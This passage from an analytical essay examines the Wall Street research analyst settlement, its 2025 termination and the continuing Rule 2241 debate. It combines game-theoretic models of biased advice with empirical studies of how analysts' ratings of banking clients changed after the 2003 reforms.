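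The banks' argument is strongest if bankers influence analysts only by what they say to them, because a muted banker says nothing. But an analyst who knows a banker is listening may ask gentler questions. The finance chief may also conclude that the research and banking departments are working together, which is the impression a bank would like to give when it wants a mandate. These effects may be small, and the GoTo and Focal cases do not help to measure them because the bankers in those cases made explicit demands.

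A ban on contact is also easier for an outsider to check than a duty to manage conflicts. To enforce the ban, an examiner needs only the list of people who joined the call and the list of exceptions, whereas enforcing the duty requires judging whether the firm's precautions were reasonable in that situation. The ban prohibits some harmless calls, but it leaves a firm less room to decide in its own favor.

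### The 2025 termination

In June 2025 Piper Sandler and Stifel, the successors to two of the sanctioned banks, asked the court to free them from terms they called "onerous". They objected to having to maintain firewalls when few of their rivals faced the same requirements (Jonathan Stempel, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*, Reuters, 2025). More of the sanctioned banks filed motions in December.

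The banks argued that Rule 2241 already dealt with the same conflicts and that the settlement was written in the expectation that such a rule would replace it. They added that a separate regime for a few firms imposed costs without giving investors more protection. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) supported them in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*. He pointed out that the terms came from an enforcement case and had never gone through the public comment process that applies to ordinary rules. He also blamed the regulations for a decline in research on smaller companies, a claim that needs separate evidence.

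On December 5, 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that it consented to ending the remaining undertakings. In its court filing that day, the SEC (2025) consented "without adopting or joining" the banks' motions. It cited the clause in Addendum A that anticipated future changes, said that Rule 2241 "addresses the same issues and concerns as the Judgment", and concluded that the modification was in the public interest. The reasoning fills little more than a paragraph and mentions no data on how the barriers had affected research.

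*SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher, went further and said the SEC had acknowledged that the rule superseded the terms. The filing makes a narrower claim. It relies on the clause that let the SEC agree to change terms no rule had explicitly replaced, if it did not think the change harmful.

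Several law firms' commentaries from early December describe the change as subject to court approval, which the court gave on December 16. A record in NYU's database shows that Judge Jennifer Rochon, in the Morgan Stanley case, granted the motion to terminate "the remaining provisions in Sections I and II", which contained the separation and disclosure terms. The independent research requirement, in Section III, was always limited to five years. No party opposed the motion.

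The arguments for termination are in some tension. Simpson Thacher thought the practical effect of termination "may be limited" because Rule 2241 imposes many of the same requirements. If so, ending the settlement also saves the banks little. The savings the banks described come mainly from contacts that the settlement prohibited and the rule permits, so the two differ on that point. The disagreement is about whether those contacts are dangerous enough to justify the cost of preventing them.

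### Levitt's objection

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC during the dot-com years, objected in the Wall Street Journal on December 21, 2025. According to Cook's reply, Levitt thought the industry rules were inadequate and emphasized the chaperones. Cook summarized the settlement as requiring a chaperone for every communication between research and banking, whatever its content. That overstates Addendum A, which exempted unrelated conversations from the beginning, but the settlement was much stricter than Rule 2241 about the conversations it covered.

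Levitt cited an analyst who improperly solicited business in a 2014 share offering. Cook answered that the analyst worked for a firm outside the settlement, that FINRA punished the firm under its own rules, and that several sanctioned banks committed the same offense in the same offering. That fairly answers the claim that only the settlement could deal with such conduct. It doesn't show that chaperones were useless, because nobody knows how many improper conversations they prevented. Cook also has an interest in the reputation of FINRA, which he runs and which wrote Rule 2241, and Levitt has an interest in the ideas from his time at the SEC.

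Two senior SEC officials, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also replied to Levitt, calling the settlement "provisional" and accusing its defenders of preferring "nostalgia over progress", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The sunset clause supports their view that the drafters meant the settlement to be provisional, but it left the SEC and the court to decide whether the replacement rules protect investors equally well.

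### Proposals to loosen Rule 2241

The rule that replaced the settlement is under review. FINRA held a roundtable on research in January 2026, and in an April progress report FINRA (2026) listed "streamlining research rules consistent with applicable statutes" among its projects. Those statutes include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires separation between analysts and investment bankers, so FINRA cannot remove that requirement on its own.

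Progress has been slow. According to one 2026 agenda, FINRA had consulted its board and was drafting a regulatory document on research. According to a later agenda, which mentions a September event, FINRA was still gathering views, and the next step was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 or later. Rule 2241 still applies while FINRA decides what to propose.

In *Form Meets Function*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, complains that firms spend time identifying supposed conflicts that the analysts themselves don't know about. It wants to replace some specific disclosures with a standard sentence saying that the firm may do business with the company and may own its shares. Firms would add details when they judged a conflict to be material.

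The complaint has some merit, because an analyst who doesn't know that a company is a client can't favor it for that reason. But an investor can't learn which companies are paying the bank from a standard warning that appears on every report. Addendum A put a similar warning on the first page of every report, in addition to the specific disclosures that other rules required.

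## Theory: what separating analysts from bankers can and cannot change

The settlement cut the link between analysts' pay and banking fees and restricted what bankers could say to analysts. Economic models of advice help distinguish these two remedies. In these models, an adviser's honesty depends on what he wants, and a conversation matters only if it changes what he wants or knows.

### Advice from someone with a stake

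The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser who knows the truth sends a message to a listener who does not, and the listener then makes a decision. The message costs nothing to send, and the listener cannot check it. In stock research, the adviser is an analyst who knows what a share is worth, and the listener is an investor.

In the most common version, the true value is a number between 0 and 1, and every number is equally likely. The investor forms an estimate and loses the square of any error. The analyst wants the estimate to exceed the true value by a fixed amount b, called the bias, and loses the square of the estimate's distance from that target. The investor knows b.

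If b is 0.05 and the investor believes every report, an analyst who knows that a share is worth 0.50 will report 0.55. An investor who expects this subtracts 0.05, so the analyst reports 0.60. The investor then subtracts more, and soon can learn nothing from an exact figure.

Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose the analyst uses three ratings, where sell means a value below 0.133, hold means 0.133 to 0.467, and buy means anything higher. The investor takes the midpoint of each range, so the estimates are 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. An analyst whose company is worth exactly 0.133 would like the investor to believe it is worth 0.183. A sell rating produces an estimate 0.117 below that target and a hold produces one 0.117 above it, so he has no preference. He prefers sell if the value is slightly lower and hold if it is slightly higher. He can exaggerate only by a whole rating, which would move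 the investor's estimate further from his target than the accurate rating does. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, which economists call an equilibrium.

Because the same balance holds at every dividing point, each range is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, including one in which the investor ignores the analyst, but the one with the most messages is best for both sides on average.

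Within a range of length L, the investor's squared error averages L²/12, a formula that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) also uses. Averaging over the ranges gives the results below.

| Bias (b) | Messages | Dividing points | Investor's expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | None | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |

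With a bias of 0.3, the investor learns nothing and guesses 0.5 for every company. *Analysts' Disagreement and Investor Decisions* (Gick and Weissensteiner, 2018) applies the model to stock analysts and puts the limit at 1/4, above which no information gets through. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem holds.

The investor's estimates in this model are right on average, because the midpoint of each range is the right estimate for that range, but the investor can't tell where in the range the true value lies. If investors believed an analyst with a bias of 0.05, each estimate would be 0.05 too high and the squared error would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of the figure in the table, so most of the error in the model comes from distrust. Real investors who believed Merrill's ratings lost money in a way the model rules out, so the model describes wary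 professionals better than the retail customers the regulators were trying to protect.

Distrust also hurts the analyst, whose expected loss equals the investor's plus b². A bank might therefore gain if it could prove that its analysts were honest. In an unfinished draft, *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model*, Rasmusen (2008) similarly argues that someone who relays information through an expert does best if he cannot secretly bias that expert. So banks have a reason to accept a barrier that customers can see. But an individual banker gains from getting around it for his own deal, while the whole firm shares the loss of trust.

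The ranges also widen toward the top. At a bias of 0.05, the buy range covers 53 percent of possible values and the sell range 13 percent, so buy ratings are more common than sell ratings and less precise. Blodget went three years at Merrill without giving a 4 or a 5, which fits this pattern, though other explanations fit too.

### How a pay rule changes the bias

The model in *Truth and Deception* (2026) can be used to connect b to a pay formula. In it, an adviser gains from a higher price but faces a penalty for misleading people. The model reduces to Crawford and Sobel's, with a bias that shrinks as the penalty rises. Suppose an analyst gains s for each unit by which investors raise their valuation of a company, and loses e/2 times the square of the gap between that valuation and the company's true value. His best outcome is a valuation s/e above the true value, so his bias b equals s/e.

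A pay rule can therefore reduce the bias b by lowering s, the reward for a high valuation, or by raising e, the penalty for a wrong one. Addendum A did some of both, since it banned pay tied to banking revenue and rewarded accuracy. Cutting s to a fifth without changing e would lower a bias of 0.05 to 0.01 and allow seven messages instead of three.

Pay linked to the whole firm's profit makes s much smaller but not zero. Salomon earned $63 million from the AT&T offering. If Grubman had received 6 percent of that fee, roughly the ratio of his yearly pay to fees from companies he covered, his share would have been about $3.8 million. An analyst whose $1 million bonus moved in proportion to a bank's $10 billion profit would gain only $6,300 from the same fee, even if all of it were profit. That is about 600 times less, but it still rewards him for helping to win the deal. An executive who held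 many of the bank's shares would gain more, and so would an analyst who feared that research would lose staff in a bad year for banking.

The ratio also depends on e. If managers pay little attention to accuracy, even a small reward for optimism can produce a large bias. Banking fees are not the only such reward. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's list of motives for distortion includes winning corporate finance business, pleasing a company's management, and persuading investors to buy its shares. Analysts surveyed by Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) described strong relationships with management as fundamental to their success, so even an analyst with no banking bonus has reason not to anger a finance chief who takes his calls.

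A reform can also achieve nothing if the bias starts high enough. If b is halved from 0.6 to 0.3, the investor learns nothing from the analyst before or after the change. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a version of the rule in which the number of possible messages rises as b falls below 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24. Lowering b between these thresholds still helps the investor. For example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves two messages but cuts the expected squared error from 0.061 to 0.031, because the ranges the two messages cover become more equal.

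Paying for accuracy has its own problem. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2006) finds that experts who want to be thought well informed can credibly pass on only part of what they know. An analyst with surprising evidence may move toward the common view because he worries that investors will take an unusual report as a sign of bad information. Penalties for lying do not restore full honesty either in the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Advisers still inflate their claims, and those with the best news all send the highest message available, so a "strong buy" can stay vague about how good the news is.

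### What an analyst knows without talking to a banker

A ban on communication works best when it keeps the analyst from learning something he would act on. Suppose he covers five companies, one of which is a client of his bank. He would favor the client by 0.05 and the others not at all. If he cannot tell which company is the client, he does best by treating each one as if his bias toward it were the average, 0.01. He can then send seven different messages about each company, and the expected squared error is 0.003.

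If he and the investors know which company is the client, he can report honestly on the other four, but his rating of the client is again limited to three messages, with an expected squared error of 0.016. The average error over the five companies is still about 0.003. His ignorance therefore keeps the error from falling entirely on the bank's clients, whose ratings the bank most wants to influence, but it does not make his research more accurate overall.

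It is nearly impossible to keep an analyst from knowing who the firm's banking clients are. A company that sells shares to the public files a prospectus naming its underwriters, and merger announcements often name the advisers. Industry rules even required specific disclosures of banking relationships in the analyst's own reports. An analyst also knows, without being told by a banker, that a client would prefer a buy rating to a sell. At CSFB, the analyst who had learned the technology bankers' "unwritten rules" could have followed them even if an information barrier had cut off all contact with the bankers.

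A banker may know facts that do not appear in filings, such as that a company is about to choose an underwriter, or that one client will leave over a downgrade that another would tolerate. The firewall could keep these facts from analysts. It could also stop a banker from demanding a precise rating, like the demand for a 3-1 rather than a 3-2 on GoTo.

Grubman's blocked downgrades are good evidence that such demands matter. He already knew which telephone companies were Salomon's clients, and he still planned to downgrade them before the bankers called. But a call from the head of investment banking influenced him partly because bankers scored analysts and the firm expected research to bring in fees. With different pay rules, he might have ignored it. Salomon had neither a rule against such calls nor one separating analysts' pay from banking, so the case cannot show which would have done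 more.

### Investors who cannot tell which analysts are honest

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the investor knows the analyst's bias exactly. A real investor may not have read the filings and cannot see whether a banker called the analyst. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who are unsure whether an analyst shares their interests. They find that any such doubt makes full honesty impossible, even for an unbiased analyst, and that rating categories like those brokers use arise without anyone imposing them. Under certain conditions, an unbiased analyst can convince investors of bad news but never of good news.

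A simplified example shows why. Half of 100 companies are good investments, and one analyst rates each company. Four in five analysts report honestly, and the rest call everything a buy. All 50 good companies get a buy, and so do 10 of the 50 bad ones. A buy is right only 83 percent of the time, while a sell is always right. Investors have to doubt the honest analysts' buys as well, because they can't tell which analysts are honest.

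A barrier therefore makes good news more believable only if it restrains analysts and investors believe that it does. The settlement's terms were public, but the independent monitors' reports on whether the firms followed them were confidential, so a bank that complied carefully could not easily show investors that it was better than one that did not. The quarterly lists of ratings and price targets helped more, though an investor would need several years of them to tell honesty from luck.

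A second analyst does not always solve the problem. In an example based on Gick and Weissensteiner's, one analyst has a bias of 1/12 and another a bias of 1/8. The first can tell the investor whether the value is above or below 1/3, and the second whether it is above or below 1/4. (The paper mistakenly swaps the two dividing points.) If neither analyst reacts to the other, combining their ratings lowers the expected squared error only from 0.028 to 0.026.

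Gick and Weissensteiner report that earlier theorists found a second analyst adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction and the second hears the first report before speaking. Gick and Weissensteiner argue that an investor can do better by committing in advance to how to use both reports. Few retail customers do this, so for them the benefit of a second opinion depends mostly on how much less biased it is than the first.

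### Reputation and competition

In *Conflicts of Interest, Information Provision and Competition in Banking* (2004), the working paper behind their 2007 journal article, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro argue that separation is not the only way to get honest advice. In their model, two banks sell financial products such as life insurance and pensions. Each customer needs one product but does not know which. A bank can pay to find out, and it loses reputation for each customer it misleads into buying the wrong one.

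If only one bank exists and it sells only the product that suits most customers, it recommends that product to everyone. If a competing bank sells the less popular product, that bank gains by giving honest advice, because it keeps the customers who need its product and would otherwise earn no profit. It has to keep its price no higher than the loss to its reputation from lying, or customers will know that lying is profitable.

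Advice is then honest whenever the reputation cost is at least f/(1−q), where f is the cost of researching a customer's needs and q is the share of customers suited to the more popular product. If the research costs $2 per customer and 60 percent of customers suit that product, the reputation cost must be at least $5. When customers cannot see whether the bank did the research, the minimum rises to $8.33, because the bank might save the $2 and guess. For an independent adviser the minimum stays at $5, although Bolton and colleagues warn that such an adviser may have less reputation to lose.

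A bank that sells both products and faces no competition also tells the truth, because it charges the same price for each and gains nothing by sending a customer to the wrong one. This is a real argument against separation, but it fits brokerage better than investment banking. A broker may earn the same commission on any share, whereas a bank earns far more when a client's shares do well than when an unrelated company's do. Bolton and colleagues note that the conflict in the analyst cases is not exactly the one in their model.

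Reputation also did little to restrain Merrill's analysts, who were candid about GoTo with an institutional client but not with the public. Retail investors who relied on the published rating had less information than that client and less business to withdraw.

### What a barrier may cost

Bankers sometimes need an analyst's honest opinion. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) opens with a banker who knows little about a deal's value until her research team investigates. A bank that sells bad shares can lose customers and face lawsuits, so its interests here may be close to those of an honest analyst. By Crawford and Sobel's logic, people with similar interests can tell each other a great deal. If a barrier stops them from talking, the bank may go ahead with an offering that the analyst would have blocked, which also hurts investors who never see the research.

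Merrill's Internet analysts did veto offerings, though the record does not show how many bad ones they stopped. The settlement also preserved much of this exchange between analysts and bankers through chaperones and the commitment committee. Informal warnings were more likely to be lost, because an analyst with doubts about a possible client could not raise them with bankers himself and might have to wait until someone asked him.

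Whether a ban on talks between analysts and bankers is worthwhile also depends on how well the pay rule works. If an analyst has almost no bias, the talks are useful and fairly safe, so the firewall prevents little harm. But if his pay still rewards optimism, he can learn from the talks where optimism would be most valuable. The banks' case for ending the settlement in 2025 is therefore stronger if pay and supervision rules had already changed what analysts wanted. A chaperone is a compromise, because he can stop a banker from making threats but still let an analyst explain why a deal is bad.

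### Predictions that data can test

If the reforms lowered b, analysts should have become less optimistic. In the model with three ratings, lowering the bias from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the share of companies in the top range from 53 to 37 percent and raises the share in the bottom range from 13 to 29 percent. Affiliation bias, the extra optimism of analysts whose employers have a banking relationship with the company, should also shrink. Affiliation bias is the better test because falling markets can make all analysts less optimistic, but should affect affiliated and unaffiliated analysts of the same company similarly.

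Ratings should also have become more informative, so that shares rated buy later perform better relative to shares rated sell, and prices respond more when an analyst changes a rating. Lower optimism alone would not ensure this, because a bank could order its analysts to issue more sells and get a balanced list that gives investors no information. The number of ratings also limits the improvement. At a bias of 0.01, seven messages would reduce the expected squared error to 0.003, but a bank that kept three ratings could reduce it only to about 0.010.

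If analysts were still rewarded for optimism, their bias should have shifted to behavior the rules did not cover. They might stop covering a weak client instead of downgrading it, or keep the rating neutral and praise the company by phone. They might also favor companies for reasons unrelated to investment banking. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007) found that analysts favored shares held by their employer's mutual funds, and *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) linked higher ratings to brokerage business as well as investment banking. A study that counts only buy and sell ratings would miss some of this bias.

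Comparing banks could help separate the effects of the pay rules from those of the firewall. After 2003, industry rules restricted analysts' pay at all the large banks, but only the sanctioned banks had the settlement's stricter limits on contact. If contact mattered much, affiliation bias should have fallen more at those banks. If the firewall worked mainly by keeping analysts from knowing about deals, the fall should have been largest where a deal was still secret and smallest where a prospectus had already named the bank.

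## Recommendation data from before and after 2003

Several analysts usually rate the same company at the same time, so researchers can check whether an analyst's employer affects the rating. If the analyst at the company's underwriter says buy while most others say hold, the company's prospects cannot explain the gap, because they are all rating the same company. A single gap may be honest disagreement, but if underwriters' analysts are more favorable on average across thousands of ratings, the banking relationship is probably part of the reason.

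### How the comparisons work

In a typical study, researchers give each rating a number, such as 5 for a strong buy and 1 for a strong sell, and subtract the median rating of all analysts covering the company. They then average these relative ratings separately for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. The difference between the two averages is the affiliation bias. To test a reform, they calculate the bias before and after it, both at the banks it covered and at banks it did not. The figures below are invented.

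| Affiliation bias | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks under the reform | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Other banks | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The bias fell by 0.20 at the reformed banks and by 0.05 elsewhere, so the researchers would attribute 0.15 of the fall to the reform. This assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the reform, which is a strong assumption because the sanctioned banks included the largest in the industry and had just been through a public scandal.

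Researchers also test whether ratings help investors. They measure how far a share price moves in the days around a new rating to see whether investors treated it as news. They then track returns on the recommended shares over the next months to see whether acting on the rating was profitable. An honest rating can fail both tests if investors already knew what the analyst had worked out.

### Ratings of client companies before the reforms

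Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied listed companies that sold more shares. Analysts at the banks that led or co-managed the sale gave significantly better recommendations and growth forecasts than unaffiliated analysts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Carapeto and Gietzmann (2006), in *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, suggest this is because a company's accounts soon prove an inflated earnings forecast wrong, whereas a buy rating is much harder to refute. They add that investors who followed the affiliated analysts did no worse than those who followed others. Closer access to the company may have made up for the bias.

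Michaely and Womack (1999) studied companies going public and reached a harsher conclusion. According to Carapeto and Gietzmann's summary, the underwriters' analysts were biased and the shares they rated buy performed worse. A newly listed company has a short record and few analysts covering it, so investors have little to check an underwriter's opinion against.

Neither comparison shows what caused the optimism. A company may choose an underwriter because the bank's analyst already likes it, in which case the good opinion came before the fee. To get around this problem, O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) studied when analysts changed their ratings. For companies that issued shares from 1994 to 2001, they estimated how likely an analyst was to change a rating at each moment, given that it had not changed so far. Carapeto and Gietzmann report that affiliated analysts held back bad news and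 were quicker with good news. O'Brien and colleagues could see why a company would hire a bank whose analyst admired it, but the only reason they could see for wanting an analyst who was slow to downgrade was to delay bad news. Grubman's late downgrades of six telephone companies are an example.

Analysts may also choose to follow companies they like and be sincerely too hopeful about them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, test this by comparing the recommendations and earnings forecasts that analysts issue at the same time. If an analyst is sincerely too optimistic, both should be too high. In Lin and McNichols's study, affiliated analysts issued high recommendations but not high earnings forecasts, which suggests deliberate distortion. This isn't conclusive, because their growth forecasts were also high, and an analyst can sincerely expect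 ordinary profits next year and excellent ones later.

### Whether optimism won banking business

Bankers pressured analysts because they believed favorable research brought in deals. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003), in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, tested this belief on 16,625 American debt and share offerings sold between December 1993 and June 2002. For each offering, they compared the bank or banks that won the lead role with other active banks that did not.

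An analyst may rate a company more favorably when the bank already expects to win its business, so simply comparing ratings with winners would mislead. Ljungqvist and colleagues therefore estimated three equations in turn. The first predicts whether a bank covers the company, since banks often start coverage because of past business. The second uses the analyst's reputation and the fees at stake to predict how favorable the analyst's rating will be relative to ratings from other banks. The third estimates the bank's chance of winning from that predicted rating, rather than the actual one, and from the bank's reputation and history with the company.

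They found no evidence that a more favorable rating or a recent upgrade raised a bank's chance of winning either kind of offering. The bank's share of the company's earlier offerings mattered far more, and past lending mattered somewhat. Before share offerings, the more reputable analysts and banks tended to give less aggressive ratings.

This is hard to reconcile with AT&T's choice of underwriters in 2000, which rested largely on its view of the banks' analysts, though one very large deal can be an exception to an average. How the study measures optimism may also matter. If every bank competing for a deal rates the company a buy, none of them gains an advantage, but a bank that gave a lower rating could still lose the business. CSFB's analyst heard such a threat after he published cautious comments. Because the study holds the bank's past relationship with the company constant, it also leaves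 out any effect favorable research had in building that relationship. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite a study by Cliff and Denis (2003) suggesting that whether a company changes underwriters after its first offering is related to analysts' behavior.

The finding still weakens the idea that banks could win the next deal with a higher rating. If it is right, many bankers were pressing analysts for ratings that did little to win business, and banks would have lost less business than they feared by publishing honest research.

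### Who lost money on biased ratings

Inflated ratings do little harm to investors who see through them. Agrawal and Chen found that share prices and trading volumes responded to conflicted analysts' rating changes as if investors knew about the conflicts and discounted the opinions accordingly, even during the bubble. The shares' performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the conflict. These investors behaved much like the wary listener in Crawford and Sobel's model.

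Prices mostly reflect the trades of investors with a lot of money, however, and small investors may have done worse. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) cites De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), who studied trading in the period when analysts at the sanctioned banks allegedly issued biased ratings. They found signs of a systematic transfer of wealth from individuals to institutions. Both findings can be true if institutions discounted the ratings and sold to individuals who believed them. GAO also cites the economist Erik Sirri, who argued that the enforcement cases never established a clear link between the conflicts and investors' losses.

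Institutional investors may also have restrained analysts, who depend on them for trading commissions and for votes in performance rankings. *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, which covers 1994 to 2000, reports that ratings relative to the consensus rose with a bank's ties to the company and with pressure to generate trading, but were lower for companies with more institutional owners. Bias therefore seems to have been worst in stocks with few institutional owners, where individual investors had the least help in spotting it.

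### The fall in buy ratings

At the peak of the boom, banks and brokers had 35 buy ratings outstanding for every sell, and by June 2003 they had three for every sell. According to GAO, these figures come from Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), whose sample begins in January 1996.

The settlement cannot have caused most of this change. The share of buys began to fall in mid-2000, two years before the first new industry rules took effect, and the sample ends about two months after the SEC filed its complaints. Internet and telephone companies were failing in those years, and an honest analyst would have cut many ratings anyway. A better clue to the effect of regulation is that buys fell more sharply at the sanctioned banks than elsewhere after the self-regulators adopted Rule 2711 in 2002. The crash hit all banks, but the sanctioned ones may have had more buy ratings to cut because they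 had promoted more of the failed companies.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, chose dates that reduce the problem. They compared November 2000 to August 2002 with September 2002 to December 2004. Share prices fell for most of the first period and rose for most of the second, so the market alone should have made analysts more optimistic, but optimistic ratings became less frequent.

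GAO reviewed six studies of analyst optimism, and five found fewer positive ratings after the reforms, more negative ones, or both. Guan, Lu and Wong (2011) followed analysts through 2007 and found that those at sanctioned banks had become less favorable than other analysts rating the same shares. The sixth, a working paper by Leslie Boni (2005), found more optimism after the settlement, but GAO notes that it did not control for differences between analysts.

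### Ratings of client companies after the reforms

Kadan and colleagues tested whether analysts still favored their firms' banking clients after the reforms, since buy ratings could have become less common for all companies without that bias disappearing. Before the reforms, an analyst whose firm had recently underwritten a company's shares was more likely than other analysts to rate it a buy. Afterwards, an underwriting relationship no longer predicted an optimistic rating.

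Affiliated analysts were still reluctant to give bad ratings to their banks' clients. In an earlier version of *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Wang and Kadan found that analysts in general hesitated to be pessimistic about companies that had recently sold shares, and that the underwriters' own analysts hesitated more. An unaffiliated bank may hope to win such a company's next deal, which would give its analyst a reason to be lenient too. Analysts may also have quietly stopped covering some companies instead of publishing sell ratings, and a ratings database doesn't record opinions that analysts withheld.

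Chen and Chen (2009) examined the conflict using data from 1994 to 2005. As GAO describes their study, before Rule 2711 analysts gave higher ratings to companies that raised more outside money and to companies whose securities the analyst's employer underwrote. Both links weakened after the rule but did not disappear.

They also compared analysts' ratings with the share values implied by the analysts' own earnings forecasts. An analyst whose forecast implies a value of $40 a share should normally recommend the share at $30 and not at $50. The link between ratings and implied values became significantly stronger after Rule 2711. Barniv, Hope and colleagues (2009) found that the link was negative in the 1990s, when analysts tended to favor shares that looked expensive on their own forecasts. It became less negative after October 2000 and turned positive after the 2002 and 2003 reforms.

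The October 2000 change coincided with Regulation Fair Disclosure, an SEC rule that stopped companies from giving important news privately to favored analysts. Before then, an analyst who annoyed a company's managers risked losing useful information, regardless of what the bankers wanted. Chen and Palmon (2022) treat this rule and the settlement as two changes that together reshaped what analysts knew. A comparison of the late 1990s with 2004 includes the effects of both, so some of the difference may be due to the earlier rule rather than the settlement.

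### From five ratings to three

Rule 2711 made firms disclose what percentage of their ratings amounted to buy, hold or sell, whatever labels they used. Many firms then replaced their five-step scales with three-step ones, which can shrink the measured gap between analysts' ratings even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose an underwriter's analyst rates a client a strong buy while everyone else rates it a buy. The gap is one step on the old scale and zero on the new one, where all of them rate it a buy.

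Tseng and Wilson (2019), in *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response*, examined ratings around mergers and share offerings. Optimism fell mainly among analysts whose employers had adopted a three-rating scale, and it generally fell more among those with the strongest incentives to please a company. For share offerings, they converted old ratings to the new scale, counting a strong buy as a buy, which corrects for the simple relabeling in the example. Conversion cannot undo every effect of a new scale, because a firm may also have moved its weaker buys down to hold.

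The new scale may have had a real effect as well. On a five-step scale, an analyst could signal doubt about a client by cutting its rating from strong buy to buy, without giving an unfavorable rating. With three ratings, the next step down from buy is hold, and the firm's published percentages make a shortage of holds and sells obvious. But eleven of the twelve sanctioned banks switched scales immediately after the reforms, which Tseng and Wilson say makes it very difficult to separate the effect of the new scale from that of the settlement's other terms at those banks.

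### Whether ratings became more useful

The evidence on usefulness is weaker than the evidence on optimism. GAO grouped the results of its ten studies by question, and some studies addressed more than one question.

| Question | Studies | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did ratings become less optimistic? | 6 | Five found that they did, one found the opposite |
| Did following ratings become more profitable? | 3 | One found that it did |
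| Did investors treat ratings as more informative? | 4 | One found a stronger reaction, three found a weaker or unchanged one |
| Did earnings forecasts improve? | 2 | One found less overestimation, one found that investment banks' forecasts became less accurate relative to others' |

Kadan and colleagues help explain the third row. They found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative.

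Suppose, for example, that an analyst follows 100 companies and rates 80 buy, 18 hold and 2 sell. The buys include many mediocre companies, so a buy means little, but the two sells must be very bad companies. The firm then wants a more balanced list, and the analyst changes the ratings to 45 buys, 40 holds and 15 sells. A buy now means more because the group is more select, but a sell means less because some of the sells are only mediocre. Whether investors gain overall depends on how well the analyst can tell the middling companies apart, and having fewer grades makes the ratings coarser. In Crawford and Sobel's model, similarly, reducing bias helps less when the number of ratings stays small.

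Guan, Lu and Wong found a relative decline in the accuracy of investment banks' forecasts. Separating analysts from bankers might have caused it, because bankers know things about companies and industries, and analysts who can't talk to them may forecast worse. Regulation Fair Disclosure might also explain the decline, if analysts at the big banks had the best private access to managers and so lost the most when that access ended.

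*Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?*, by Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, examines the "top pick" label, which analysts used extensively after the settlement to mark their favorites among the shares they rated buy. A portfolio of top picks earned 17.6 percent a year more than the researchers' benchmark for normal returns, and the picks had more investment value than ordinary buy ratings. So analysts had useful information that the three rating grades couldn't express. But the label also creates a new opportunity for bias, as Birru and colleagues recognize, because a bank can reserve it for its clients' shares without changing any ratings. Both institutions and individuals traded on the picks. According to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, institutions got better recommendations after the settlement, while retail investors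 fared differently.

### The sanctioned banks compared with the others

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) comes closest to isolating the settlement's effect beyond that of the industry rules. It compares the twelve sanctioned banks with other large banks from 1998 to 2009. Analysts at both groups had to follow the industry rules, but only the twelve had faced the investigation and were bound by Addendum A.

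Earlier studies mostly counted an analyst as affiliated only if the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares. Corwin and colleagues also counted analysts whose bank had underwritten the company's bonds or advised it on a merger. Established companies sell bonds far more often than new shares, so under the older definition many analysts were counted as unaffiliated even though the company was a paying client of their bank. Corwin and colleagues measured each rating against the median rating for the same company, as in the first example above.

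Before the settlement, affiliated analysts at both groups of banks were too favorable. Larocque's summary, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes how the groups diverged afterwards. At the sanctioned banks, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent, the largest of several estimates. A drop of that size would shrink a gap of 0.30 of a rating step between affiliated and other analysts to less than 0.06. The remaining bias kept shrinking and was gone by the end of the period.

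At the other banks, affiliated analysts stayed strongly biased, giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than their unaffiliated peers. Nearly all the sanctioned banks had changed their rating scales, but according to Larocque, that change does not explain the difference between the sanctioned banks and the others.

At the sanctioned banks, the bias that remained after 2003 seems to have come from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased throughout.

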